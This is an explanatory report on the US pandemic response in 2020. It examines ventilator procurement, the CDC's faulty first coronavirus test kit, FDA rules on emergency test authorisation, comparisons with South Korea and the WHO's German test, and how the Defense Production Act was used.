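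Doctors changed their practice during the same months. Early on, they intubated many patients quickly. They then learned to turn patients onto their sides or stomachs and to give oxygen through high-flow nasal tubes or masks. They also worried that ventilators could injure patients and that intubation could expose staff to the virus. The projected share of hospital patients needing a ventilator fell from a third in the spring to less than a quarter by August.

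The forecasts were also too high. Infections spread out over a longer period than the models had projected, and states shared machines. Dan Adelman, an operations researcher at the University of Chicago, had calculated that the country would need just over 100,000 ventilators in the worst case, if states shared none. He said the government ordered twice that many. HHS blamed the states for requesting far more than they needed, though a state that expected FEMA to cut its request had good reason to inflate it.

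By August HHS had handed out 15,057 ventilators and had 95,713 in stock. All but about 1,400 of the stocked machines came from the pandemic contracts, so those sent to the states were probably almost all from the old reserve. Hospitals had also bought their own. *National Estimates of Increase in US Mechanical Ventilator Supply* (Tsai, Orav and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,712 hospitals, which reported about 22,000 more adult ventilators in 2020 than in 2019. The states with the most intensive-care patients did not add more than the others, although the survey could not track machines that moved between hospitals during a wave.

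HHS began cancelling ventilator orders at the end of August. Bloomberg's *U.S. Prematurely Cancels Ventilator Contracts with Three Makers* reports that Philips stopped at 12,300 of the 43,000 ventilators ordered, Vyaire at no more than 4,000 of 22,000, and Hamilton Medical at no more than 4,518 of 25,574. These figures seem to conflict with GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020), in which officials state that nearly all of about 181,000 priority-rated ventilators had arrived by September. The officials were presumably using the reduced orders as their total. Subtracting the cancellations from the 198,000 ventilators on all ten contracts leaves about 128,000, which is consistent with the 120,000 that HHS later reported in stock, according to the Center for Health Security (2022).

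### Was overbuying reasonable insurance?

Navarro argued that it was best to have "too many ventilators rather than too few", and in May Adelman said he would probably prefer the same, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Becoming king of ventilators may result in unexpected glut*. That was sensible in March and April. *A rapidly deployable individualized system for augmenting ventilator capacity* reports early estimates of a national shortfall of 45,000 to 160,000 ventilators. American agencies commonly value a prevented death at around $10 million, so a one-in-ten chance of preventing 2,900 deaths would have justified the $2.9 billion HHS committed. Nobody knew in April that treatment would change, and a larger wave did come that winter.

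Buying early would have drawn criticism too. Lewis Rubinson, a lung specialist who worked on the government's early studies, told ProPublica that if officials had bought a million ventilators, reporters would be writing about "the boondoggle of all these devices that never got used".

The insurance argument does not justify the price, and it weakens as the number of machines grows. The American health care system had about 160,000 ventilators of all kinds at the start of the outbreak, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. Another 198,000 would have more than doubled that, with no matching increase in nurses and respiratory therapists. The first 20,000 might have saved many lives in a bad April, but few staff would have been available to run the last 50,000.

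Navarro also expected the surplus to be useful abroad. USAID's inspector general found that the agency's COVID-19 strategy did not support the donations (American Oversight, *USAID Watchdog Report Sheds Light on U.S. Ventilator Exports During Pandemic*, 2021). More than half of the donated ventilators went to upper-middle-income or rich countries. By December 2020, the State Department knew where the ventilators were and how hospitals were using them in only 12 of 43 countries.

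## Why did the CDC's first test fail?

The CDC's first coronavirus test kits reached public health laboratories in early February 2020, when the United States had few confirmed cases. Most of the laboratories found that the kits falsely detected virus in pure water. One component had a design flaw, and stray genetic material had contaminated another. The CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking them.

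### How a PCR test finds a virus

A PCR (polymerase chain reaction) test copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. The coronavirus carries its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first converts RNA in the patient's sample into DNA. Short pieces of laboratory-made DNA, called primers, then attach at either end of the chosen stretch, and a second enzyme builds a new copy starting from each primer. The machine heats the mixture to separate the strands, then cools it so the copying can repeat. Each round roughly doubles the number of copies, so 40 rounds could in principle turn one molecule into about a trillion.

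Another short piece of DNA, the probe, makes the copying visible. It attaches between the two primers and carries a fluorescent dye at one end and a chemical that keeps the dye dark at the other. When the enzyme copies that stretch, it cuts the probe apart, and the freed dye glows. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the CDC's description of its test, counts a signal as positive if the glow crosses a set threshold within 40 rounds. The test could reliably detect as few as five copies of viral RNA in a reaction.

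At that sensitivity, a few stray molecules can ruin a test, so laboratories run controls alongside patients' samples. The positive control contains a synthetic copy of the viral target and must glow, while the negative control contains purified water and must stay dark. If the water glows, viral material has got into the chemicals or the chemicals are producing a signal by themselves, and the CDC's kit had both problems.

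### What the kit contained

The kit had three sets of primers and probes, named N1, N2 and N3, each for a different stretch of the same viral gene. N1 and N2 matched only the new virus. N3 matched the whole family of SARS-like coronaviruses, so that the test might still detect the virus if it mutated elsewhere. According to federal lawyers' interview notes obtained by BuzzFeed News, the designers also chose N3 because they had to start before they had the new virus's genome. A fourth set detected a human gene, to confirm that the swab had collected usable material.

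A patient counted as positive only if N1, N2 and N3 all gave a signal, and as negative only if none did. Any other result was inconclusive, and the laboratory had to repeat the test and then consult the CDC. This rule made N3 a less useful backup than it appears. If a mutation had stopped N1 from detecting the virus, signals from the other two sets would still have given only an inconclusive result. A false signal from any one set could also make an uninfected patient's result inconclusive.

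The test worked in the CDC's own laboratories. *Initial Public Health Response and Interim Clinical Guidance*, an early CDC account, reports that the CDC had an in-house version within a week of the genome's publication on 10 January. By 27 February the CDC had used it on 2,923 specimens from 998 people, or about 70 a day. Hong Kong was running 700 to 800 tests a day by early February. The kits were supposed to let state and city laboratories share the work.

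### Three laboratories

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes how three CDC laboratories divided the work on the test kits. The Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory (the "respiratory laboratory") designed the test and checked its quality. The Biotechnology Core Facility (the "core laboratory") made the primers and probes. A third laboratory put them into vials and packed the kits.

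The riskiest decision, made in the first days, was to have the core laboratory make templates, which are short synthetic copies of the viral targets, at the same time as the primers and probes. The respiratory laboratory asked for the templates because it needed positive control material to check its design, the CDC had no samples of the virus, and outside manufacturers could not supply a substitute for at least ten days. The core laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart because templates can contaminate primers and probes. It refused the request at first, then agreed, using separate machines in separate rooms. BuzzFeed News reports that the CDC had taken the same risk in 2012 with its test for MERS, another coronavirus disease, and had contaminated that test too.

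Most of the dates below come from the *Summary of the Findings of the Immediate Office of the General Counsel's* (2020), HHS's official account of the failure.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 January | The core laboratory makes the first templates |
| 23–27 January | The core laboratory makes primers and probes in bulk for the kits |
| 28 January | The respiratory laboratory receives the bulk material for checking and processing |
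| 29–30 January | The packaging laboratory fills the vials, with the positive controls a day later and in a separate room |
| 1–2 February | Finished kits go to a distribution warehouse before the final quality check |
| 4 February | The FDA authorises the test |
| 5 February | Kits start going out to public health laboratories |
| 6 February | The final check suggests that a third of kits could fail |
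| 8 February | Laboratories begin reporting failures |
| 26 February | The CDC allows laboratories to use the kits without N3 |
| 28 February | The CDC has distributed an improved kit to its network |
| 15 March | The FDA issues a new authorisation for the test without N3 |

NPR's *CDC Report* describes the internal CDC review that gave the result of 6 February. An earlier round of checks had used the wrong procedure. The CDC had not set a pass mark that kits had to meet before release, so the decision fell to Stephen Lindstrom, who ran the respiratory laboratory. Three officials told NPR that he chose not to recall the kits. NPR says there was still time to stop the kits, but shipping had begun the day before. A warning on 6 February would have gained about two days, since the laboratories had found the fault by the 8th. A proper check in the last days of January could have kept the faulty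 kits from leaving the CDC.

### The failure and the repair

Before using a new test on patients, a laboratory must verify that it works there as it does at the CDC. Jennifer Rakeman, who directed New York City's public health laboratory, told NPR that her technicians started this check as soon as the kits arrived. Colleagues soon sent her panicked emails saying that two of the components were still giving inconclusive results after dozens of runs. According to Lindstrom's interview notes, N3 failed in 36 of the 48 laboratories that tried it. A few also had trouble with N1. (N3 therefore failed in 75 percent of laboratories, which BuzzFeed News misreads as the water test giving false positives 75 percent of the time.) By the end of the following week, only nine state or city laboratories could run the test.

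Verification protected patients, and HHS lawyers found no evidence that anyone had received a wrong result because of the fault. But laboratories that could not verify the kit had to keep sending samples to the CDC, and Rakeman said hers waited another month for a test.

The main repair was to leave out N3, since N2 had never given false signals and N3 was not needed to identify the new virus. On 26 February, 18 days after the first reports, the CDC told laboratories they could do this with the kits they already had. But according to the HHS summary, the CDC had recognised within two weeks that the test could do without N3. Before 26 February, staff had been looking for contamination, cleaning rooms and remaking components. The CDC also hired private companies to fill new vials of N1 and N2, and later to make the components too.

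### Two faults

CDC scientists published their explanation almost two years later in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). They compared components from the first lot of kits with reference material left over from the in-house validation. For N3, they also tested a commercial supplier's version. They ran each with water instead of a sample, then sequenced the DNA from the reactions that wrongly glowed.

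N1 gave a false positive in 2 percent of the water samples tested with the kit's components and in none tested with the reference material. About a third of the DNA sequences from the false positives matched the viral target except for four changed letters. A synthetic template that the CDC had made at about the same time as the kits had the same four changes, and the virus and the kit's own positive control did not, so the template had contaminated the N1 component.

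N3 contained no trace of template, but the end of its probe could pair with the end of one of the primers. The enzyme then copied the joined pieces and cut the probe, releasing the dye with no virus present. The kit's N3 gave false signals in 97 percent of water samples, compared with 0.5 to 2 percent for the reference and commercial versions. Since even the commercial version had the problem, Lee and colleagues concluded that the design was at fault.

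The researchers could not fully explain why the kits performed so much worse. They tested some kits that were about a month old and others that were about 21 months old. False signals became more common as the kits aged, so 97 percent may overstate the rate in new kits. They suggest that the pairing got worse when the primers and probe sat together in one tube and were frozen and thawed. That would explain why early trials with fresh ingredients looked good. If 1 percent of water samples give a false signal, a scientist who runs 20 of them has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any.

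The flaw was easier to find on a computer. Lee and colleagues ran the sequences through ordinary design software, which estimates how strongly two pieces of DNA will stick together. They treated a binding energy of −9 kilocalories per mole or lower as a design problem. The N3 probe and primer had a binding energy of −10.09, while the worst N1 pairing narrowly passed at −8.91.

BuzzFeed News points out that major companies used N3 successfully in authorised tests for the rest of the pandemic. That is a fair objection to calling the design unusable, but the design could still have had a flaw that caused few false signals in some batches and a great many in others.

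### Which laboratory contaminated the kit?

The HHS Office of the General Counsel blamed the respiratory laboratory. Staff there had used positive control material several times before they handled the bulk components. Witnesses, including Timothy Stenzel, an FDA scientist who visited in late February, described loose working practices. Negative controls began to give positive results only after the components had passed through that laboratory. When the CDC retested the core laboratory's bulk material in February, it found no contamination.

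The lawyers had not fully studied the respiratory laboratory's layout and procedures, and they relied on witnesses' impressions. Others at the CDC disagreed with those witnesses. Stenzel told his superiors that researchers came and went without changing their coats, but a former CDC official told NPR that the problems were small, such as empty beakers on a counter. The lawyers also thought N3 was the contaminated component, but the later sequencing contradicted this.

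In December 2021, BuzzFeed News argued that the core laboratory had caused the contamination, citing about 50 pages of interview notes and internal emails. According to one email, the contaminant had the genetic signature of the core laboratory's early templates and did not match the positive control made by the respiratory laboratory. Engineers had also taken apart and sterilised equipment in two core laboratory rooms on 16 and 17 February 2020, and N1 was working again by the end of that month.

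The signature identifies the molecule that contaminated N1 but not where the contamination happened. The core laboratory made the templates and delivered the first of them to the respiratory laboratory on 14 January, so both laboratories had them. The cleaning is suggestive, but the CDC was also changing who made and filled the vials at about that time.

Lee and colleagues agree with the official account that the contamination probably happened during quality checks. They think it happened in a laboratory they call Lab 2, whose tasks match the respiratory laboratory's, because the template was present there and the earlier reference material was clean. But the reference material was made before the bulk batch, so it can't rule out that the core laboratory contaminated that batch. The paper's authors include Jan Pohl, the core laboratory's branch chief, but not Lindstrom or Xiaoyan Lu, who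 designed the test. The best evidence for the official account is that the core laboratory's material was clean when retested, but the HHS summary gives no data for the retest.

Geoffrey Baird, a laboratory medicine expert at the University of Washington, doubted that chemical analysis could identify the laboratory, according to BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*. The dispute matters to the reputations of those involved, but it concerns the smaller fault. Most laboratories failed on N3, a problem that cleaning would not have fixed if the 2021 paper is right.

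### What the auditors found

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the CDC's respiratory laboratory did research, with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. Neither the laboratory nor the CDC's emergency plans had a written procedure for developing and manufacturing a test kit. The laboratory's lead scientist borrowed procedures from the influenza laboratory, which made kits regularly, but many of those procedures did not fit a coronavirus.

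On 15 January he told managers that he needed about 20 more people with experience in manufacturing, quality control and regulation. He got about 13, some of them part-time. He therefore managed the project and took part in every stage of it, so nobody with enough distance from the work was in a position to stop a bad kit. When the kits failed, he also had to find out why.

Managers mostly asked when the test would be ready. The plan they heard on 15 January had no milestones, and they told the auditors that they trusted the scientists because most of the managers were not scientists. On 21 January the CDC moved the response from one of its centres to the whole agency. A laboratory task force then passed progress reports upwards, but it was not responsible for the test's quality, so the gap in oversight remained.

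The laboratories also kept records in two incompatible systems, and staff could not tell current procedures from drafts and old versions. The CDC had about four sets of quality-control procedures: one for the trial batch, one in the FDA application, one for approval to test patients at the CDC, and one in the instructions to public health laboratories. NPR's *Early CDC Coronavirus Test Came With Inconsistent Instructions And Cost The U.S* (2021) adds that the concentrations of some chemicals varied between documents, though too little to affect the results much. The CDC had issued a quality manual in 2013 but did not require its laboratories to follow it. Officials said cost was the main obstacle to an agency-wide system.

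The auditors say only that these weaknesses "may have contributed" to the failure, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Better records would not have stopped the N3 probe from sticking to its primer, but they would have made it more likely that someone noticed before the kits shipped. The auditors did not evaluate the CDC's scientific decisions, including the N3 design and the choice to develop an American test instead of using the one the World Health Organization distributed. They also did not determine where the contamination happened.

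The HHS Office of Inspector General closed four of the six recommendations on 9 May 2024 and the last two, on document control and quality management, on 17 January 2025. It recorded all six as implemented. As one of its reforms, the CDC set up a review board in March 2022. At least three CDC scientists who had no part in developing a test serve on the board and examine the test before it goes to outside laboratories.

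For a later test that detects both influenza and the coronavirus, the CDC also ran a pilot in three public health laboratories. A similar pilot in 2020 would very probably have caught the fault. If the CDC had first sent kits to three of the 48 laboratories, chosen at random, the chance that N3 worked in all three would have been about 1 percent. The pilot would have taken a few days, since laboratories noticed the problem within about two days of receiving the kits.

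### Was seven weeks fast?

The auditors credit the CDC with producing a working kit within two months of the genome's publication. It took 49 days, from 10 January to 28 February. The CDC told the auditors that advances in molecular technology had let it make this kit faster than earlier ones. CDC's *The 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (2010) gives the dates for the previous pandemic.

| Stage | H1N1 influenza, 2009 | COVID-19, 2020 |
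|---|---|---|
| Genome published | 24 April | 10 January |
| FDA authorisation | 28 April (day 4) | 4 February (day 25) |
| First kits shipped | 1 May (day 7) | 5 February (day 26) |
| Working kits in wide use or distribution | 18 May, 40 states ready to test (day 24) | 28 February, improved kit distributed (day 49) |

The table slightly understates how long the 2009 response took, because it counts from the publication of the H1N1 genome, nine days after the CDC identified the virus on 15 April. Counting from 15 April, 40 states were ready within 33 days, which is still much quicker than 49. The CDC also moved quickly in 2013, when a new bird influenza, H7N9, infected people in China. CDC's *Ten Years of Gains* (2019) says that the agency modified an existing test within days of receiving the gene sequences, and that the FDA authorised the test on 22 April, weeks after the first reported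 infections.

Both of those tests were updates of influenza kits that laboratories already used. In 2020 the CDC had to build a test for a new coronavirus without a patient sample to check it against. The claim of record speed does not hold when influenza tests are included, and the auditors give no dates for other diseases, which would be a fairer comparison. The in-house test took about a week, which was quick. Taking 26 days to make the first shipment may also have been reasonable for an unfamiliar virus, but the CDC then spent another 23 days recovering from a faulty kit.

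Lindstrom had also helped create the successful H1N1 test in 2009, while working in the influenza laboratory. That laboratory had trained staff, tested procedures and steady annual demand for kits. Before 2020, the CDC's budget for coronavirus preparedness was roughly a hundredth of what it spent preparing for pandemic influenza, according to BuzzFeed News. In effect, routine influenza work gave the agency standby capacity to make influenza tests, but it had no similar capacity for coronaviruses. The lost weeks did more damage because federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February.

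## Why were there no other tests to use instead?

The CDC's faulty kit could stall testing across the country because the FDA had authorised no other test. Hospital and university laboratories knew how to build their own, and a German test design had been public since 13 January. But until 29 February, the FDA expected every laboratory testing patients for the coronavirus to use a test it had authorised.

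### A stricter rule in an emergency

Many hospitals and universities run tests that their own laboratories have designed and made. In normal times, the FDA does not enforce its medical device rules on these "laboratory developed tests". The laboratories must still meet federal standards for staff and procedures, and those doing complex work are inspected every two years. A hospital can therefore build a test for a familiar virus, check that it works and start using it without asking the FDA's permission.

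On 4 February, the health secretary declared that the coronavirus emergency justified the use of unapproved tests. This let the FDA authorise a test if it was reasonable to believe that the test might be effective, a lower standard than for normal approval. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), an audit of the FDA's testing policy, a manufacturer's request for emergency authorisation is 100 to 200 pages long, compared with about 2,000 for full approval. The declaration therefore relaxed the rules for manufacturers but tightened them for hospital laboratories, which now needed authorisation for a kind of test they normally ran on their own responsibility.

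To get emergency use authorization, a laboratory had to show that its test worked, normally by trying it on samples from infected patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) found that most developers had limited access to samples or acceptable substitutes until mid- to late March. In its survey, 173 of the 226 developers that had looked for such material found it at least somewhat hard to obtain. Until February the FDA also wanted requests on paper, and its first template for them was 30 pages long.

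The FDA says it had no other test to authorise. It told GAO that no developer except the CDC sent it a full set of data from patient samples until the end of February. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because laboratories without samples could not produce the data, and letters to the FDA in late February showed that many did not know they were allowed to apply. A Reuters investigation in The Japan Times (2020) found that the agency began talks with outside laboratories more than five weeks before it authorised a second test.

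### What the FDA knew in February

The CDC is usually the first to get a test authorised in an outbreak, and the FDA expected the CDC's kit to cover the country's early needs. Nobody in the federal government had a plan in case the kit failed. The FDA deals with test developers and had little direct contact with the laboratories that used the tests. It knew by 12 February that 26 public health laboratories had problems with the kit, but it assumed that dozens of others were testing.

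Press reports suggested otherwise. On 21 February the FDA asked the CDC and learned, to its surprise, that only seven public health laboratories were using the kit. The CDC said that these seven and its own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs. This was possible partly because the CDC recommended testing only for people who had recently been to China or another hot spot, or had been in contact with a known case. Those criteria excluded anyone infected by a stranger in an American city.

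On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. Five days later the FDA agreed, and extended the permission to any laboratory with federal certification for the most complex work. Laboratories could now start testing patients before the FDA reviewed their data. A laboratory first had to validate its test and notify the FDA by email, and it had 15 business days to send in a full request for authorisation. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, said "We are not changing our standards for issuing Emergency Use Authorizations", according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Issues New Policy to Help Expedite Availability of Diagnostics*.

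Seven laboratories had taken up the offer by the end of the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. This suggests that the rule had held some laboratories back, but also that many were not ready to start when it was lifted. On 16 March the FDA made a similar offer to commercial manufacturers, but few used it. One manufacturer that used it told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers would not pay for its test without an authorisation. Authorised tests also qualified for protection against liability claims.

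### The cost of loosening the rules

Of the first seven laboratories, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later examined 125 requests from laboratories and found such problems in 82 of them, about two-thirds. Some of those 82 tests may still have given correct results, since a laboratory can validate a good test badly. But patients were already getting results from these tests, and the FDA sometimes took weeks or months to review one and order corrections.

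The rollout of antibody tests went worse. These tests detect signs of a past infection in the blood and cannot diagnose a current one. The FDA saw them mainly as a research tool, and on 16 March it let developers sell them without ever applying for authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed poorly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their product could diagnose COVID-19 or had FDA approval. When the FDA began requiring manufacturers to apply in early May, it had reviewed only 12. It eventually removed more than 260 from its list of tests that developers could offer. Its own officials later called the March policy "flawed".

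But reviewing every test first would have been slow. Developers submitted 731 tests between January and May 2020. The FDA authorised 117 of them in those months and another 101 over the following year. The division responsible normally handled about 100 applications a year and was now getting more than 100 a month. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 percent needed revision. Many applicants were new to the work. Among the developers surveyed, 40 percent of those with no FDA experience got their first coronavirus test authorised, compared with 20 of the 22 that had been through both an emergency authorisation and an ordinary approval.

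The FDA was also slow to tighten its rules again. At the end of September 2021, 19 months after it first relaxed them, laboratories could still offer 370 tests that the agency had not reviewed. GAO asked the FDA to decide in advance when it would start and stop tolerating unauthorised tests. In response, the FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) lists what officials will weigh: how urgently the country needs tests, the likely harm from false results, whether authorised alternatives exist, and what safeguards are available. It is not binding and has no automatic trigger, such as the failure of the only authorised test, so a hospital laboratory in the next epidemic would still have to wait for officials to decide.

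The FDA's power to make a laboratory wait is also less certain now. In 2024 the agency issued a rule applying its device regulations to laboratory developed tests in general. A federal court in Texas found that the rule exceeded the FDA's authority, and the agency did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). (AABB had joined a coalition that opposed the rule.) A laboratory challenging a future restriction would probably cite the case, although it was not about emergency authorisations.

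### The German test

The test that the World Health Organization (WHO) distributed came from the Charité, a research hospital in Berlin, and used the same PCR method as the CDC's. The WHO chose this test because it was based on the earliest published design. The agency had a German company manufacture the test and began sending it to WHO regional offices on 2 February. By 16 March, the agency had shipped nearly 1.5 million free tests to 120 countries.

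The WHO never offered its test kits to the United States, according to FactCheck.org's *Biden, Trump Wrong About WHO Coronavirus Tests* (2020). It meant them mainly for countries with weaker laboratories, though it would have responded to a request. The test had performed well. During that year's presidential campaign, Joe Biden wrongly said that the United States had refused the kits, and Donald Trump wrongly described the test as "a bad test".

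In January the CDC had good reason to build its own test. China, Japan, Thailand and France did the same, and the CDC had a working version only days after the German design appeared. In its 2023 audit of the kit's failure, the HHS Office of Inspector General notes that the CDC and German tests were created at the same time, and that this timing and American approval rules both influenced the CDC's choice. The German test would have needed FDA authorisation too.

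The decision is harder to defend after 10 February, when both agencies knew that the CDC's kit was failing. Asking the WHO for kits would not have solved much. Its shipments averaged about 12,500 tests per country, and Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that any sent to the United States would have left fewer for poorer countries. But anyone was free to copy the design, and an American company could have started making it in January as insurance. Rangarajan Sampath, the chief scientist of a non-profit that evaluates tests, warned that the same manufacturing problems could have affected any design, which is a reason to have two manufacturers.

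### South Korea

South Korea found its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States. On 27 January, with four confirmed cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting room in Seoul's main railway station. They asked for a test immediately and promised quick approval, according to The Week. South Korea authorised its first test on 4 February, according to *MFDS’ Lessons Learned amid COVID-19* (Kwon, 2021). The FDA authorised the CDC's kit on the same day.

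| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First authorised test | 4 February (a company) | 4 February (the CDC) |
| Second authorised test | 12 February (a company) | 29 February (New York State) |
| People tested by about 20 March | More than 300,000 | About 170,000 |
| People tested per 1,000 population | About 5.9 | About 0.5 |

The totals come from Caixin Global (2020), and the American total is a White House official's estimate. The Week gives 290,000 for South Korea and 71,000 for the United States. On these figures, South Korea had tested between 11 and 26 times as many people per head.

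The Korean government was applying a lesson from 2015, when an outbreak of MERS spread through the country's hospitals. People with symptoms went from hospital to hospital looking for a test, and nearly half of those who caught the disease were exposed in hospitals. Afterwards the country changed its law to allow almost instant approval of tests in an emergency. ProPublica reports that four companies then made coronavirus tests from a recipe published by the WHO, and that the country could soon test 10,000 people a day.

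Reuters describes this as a gamble, in which officials released tests after a quick check and reviewed them again later. But according to the trade publication FDAnews, the Korean authorities also inspected manufacturers' quality systems and tested the kits themselves, while the FDA relied on the developers' data. Central testing suits an emergency because a government laboratory can check many products with the few patient samples available. The HHS Office of Inspector General has since recommended that the FDA study central testing, along with paying manufacturers to stand by and certifying laboratories before an outbreak.

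South Korea also managed with very few products, having authorised five companies' kits by mid-March. The United States had authorised 23 tests by the end of March and 117 by the end of May. The important number was how many patients each product could serve, and the first four Korean companies had made enough kits for about 520,000 people. Of these, kits for 141,270 people were still in stock, according to Korea Biomedical Review, or about 12 days' supply at the country's average testing capacity.

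### Kits without swabs

By March the United States had plenty of test kits. The CDC's contractors, working under its authorisation, released more than a million tests in the first week of the month and more than 10 million in the third. Yet only about 170,000 people had been tested by 20 March.

The kit covers one step of the process. Someone must first take a sample with a suitable swab and send it to a laboratory in a tube of preserving liquid. Technicians then use separate chemicals to extract the virus's RNA and run the test on a PCR machine, which takes a limited number of samples at a time. The scarcest item limits how many patients a laboratory can test, so a laboratory with kits for 1,000 patients but extraction chemicals for 200 can test only 200 patients.

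Swabs and reagents (the chemicals used in testing) ran short in March, and the Stockpile held neither. The military flew swabs in from northern Italy, then the centre of Europe's worst outbreak. The FDA let laboratories switch to substitutes that another developer had shown to work, and it contacted more than 1,000 manufacturers to learn what else might run short. Only about a third replied. The federal government later funded new swab and reagent production.

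The supply of machines and staff also limited testing. According to the FDA, a backlog of samples early in the pandemic contributed to waits of many days for results. From May 2020, the agency gave priority to tests for machines that could process thousands of samples a day. Public health laboratories were never going to provide capacity on that scale, because they handle the first phase of an outbreak and the country depends on commercial companies after that.

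### The rapid-test slump of 2021

Antigen tests avoid the queue for machines. They detect a protein from the virus, usually within 30 minutes, and people can use some at home. However, these tests miss more infections than PCR tests. The FDA had no template for their developers until 11 May 2020, and it had authorised only 11 antigen tests by the end of that year.

In the spring and summer of 2021, vaccination spread, cases fell and people bought fewer tests. Abbott, which made one of the best-selling home tests, laid off workers and closed a plant. Demand rose again with the Delta variant in late summer, and when Omicron arrived in December, pharmacies across the country sold out. The White House promised 500 million free home tests that month, but households began to receive them only in late January, after the wave had peaked.

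Regulation explains less of this shortage than of the first one. The FDA had authorised 42 antigen tests by December 2021, up from 25 in May, although only 13 of the 42 were for home use without a prescription, and some critics thought it should have cleared more home tests sooner. Abbott already had its authorisation and cut production because it had too few buyers. A government order for the summer's surplus would have kept its production lines running, at the risk of paying for tests that expired unused.

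### How much harm did the delay do?

Just over three weeks passed between the first shipment of kits and the FDA's change of policy. Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths caused by the delay. Its effect on the epidemic is hard to estimate because small differences in the assumed rate of spread greatly change the answer. Infections grow eightfold in three weeks if they double every week, but about 38-fold if they double every four days.

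Simulations by epidemiologists found that many deaths could have been avoided that spring if Americans had begun the same distancing measures a week or two earlier. To blame the missing tests for those deaths, one must also assume that doctors would have tested people outside the CDC's narrow criteria, that swabs would not have run out, and that governors would have closed schools and businesses because of a few hundred early cases.

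Comparisons between places don't settle it either. Every American state depended on the same kit under the same rule, so comparing states can't show what would have happened with a working test. South Korea offers a partial comparison, but it also traced contacts intensively and had recent experience of a coronavirus outbreak. The harm from poor tests that reached the market is just as uncertain. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not establish how many were used or how they affected public health.

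## What did the Defense Production Act achieve?

The Defense Production Act was the federal government's strongest legal tool once masks, swabs and ventilators were running short. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep the military supplied. Some of its seven original parts let the president control wages and prices or seize private equipment, and Congress let four of the seven expire by 1953. Congress later widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness, which allowed the Act to cover face masks.

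During the pandemic, agencies used the Act to make manufacturers fill orders for respirators, ventilators and vaccine materials ahead of other orders. They used it to fund much less new production than people commonly think. Most of the health officials in charge of it had hardly used it before.

### The three parts still in force

Title I lets an agency place a priority-rated order, which a company must accept and put ahead of its unrated ones. If priority ratings alone will not secure enough supplies, the government can issue an allocation order, which can require companies to reserve materials for rated orders, divert them to a new use or limit how much goes to a particular purpose. Before controlling the distribution of a product in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting the government's needs in any other way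 would seriously disrupt ordinary supply. President Trump made that finding for medical supplies on 18 March 2020.

Title III pays for new capacity. The government can lend to companies, guarantee their bank loans, buy equipment for their factories or promise to buy what they make. A promise to buy helps a manufacturer that fears demand will vanish before a new production line has paid for itself. Normally the president must first determine that the money is needed to avert a shortfall, and defence officials say this takes 6 to 12 months. He can waive this step in an emergency, and did so for COVID-19. Congress must also provide the money.

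The most relevant of Title VII's several other powers here is the voluntary agreement, which lets competing companies share information and coordinate deliveries with limited protection from competition law. Mask makers that met to divide hospitals among themselves would ordinarily risk breaking that law. Title VII also lets the Commerce Department survey an industry and compel companies to answer, though a survey usually takes 12 to 24 months.

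### A rated order, step by step

To place a priority-rated order for respirators, HHS must be buying them for a programme approved for ratings, such as the Stockpile. The order must include the rating and the programme it supports, a delivery date, an official's signature, and a statement certifying that the order is priority-rated. HHS can include the rating from the start or add it to an existing contract, as it did with one respirator order during the pandemic.

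If the manufacturer cannot deliver every order on time, it must supply HHS's respirators first and tell HHS immediately if even those will be late. A hospital whose unrated order is delayed as a result cannot claim damages, because the Act protects companies that comply. A company that ignores the rating faces penalties such as a $10,000 fine, an amount Congress set in 1950. In 2024 FEMA proposed raising it to $100,000 for wilful violations.

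The manufacturer also needs meltblown fabric, the web of fine plastic fibres that does the filtering. It passes the rating on when it orders the fabric from a mill. The mill must put this order ahead of unrated ones, and it passes the rating to its own suppliers. One company told GAO that demand for meltblown fabric rose sharply in the spring of 2020, and that rated orders to its supplier helped it meet its delivery date.

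A rating changes the order in which the mill fills orders, but it doesn't produce more fabric. If the mill makes 100 rolls a week and has orders for 150, a respirator maker with a rated order for 40 gets all 40. The other customers, who wanted 110, share the remaining 60. Making more fabric requires another machine, paid for through Title III or by the mill's owners.

### What GAO counted

By September 2020, GAO had identified 43 contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion, that either carried a priority rating or paid for new production. A year later the count had reached 73 rated contracts and orders, 60 production projects and one voluntary agreement. The ratings followed the course of the pandemic:

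| Rated contracts and orders | March–June 2020 | July–December 2020 | January–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators, ventilators and other medical supplies | 22 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Vaccine supplies, such as syringes and vials | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 0 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Diagnostics | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| All | 25 | 33 | 15 | 73 |

No diagnostic contract had a rating before July 2020, although tests were the first thing to run short.

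The largest single figure in GAO's record is for N95 respirators. HHS and FEMA put priority ratings on orders for more than 800 million of them, over 60 times what the Stockpile held when the pandemic began. The ratings required manufacturers to supply the government before other customers, but many of these respirators would have been made anyway and gone to other buyers.

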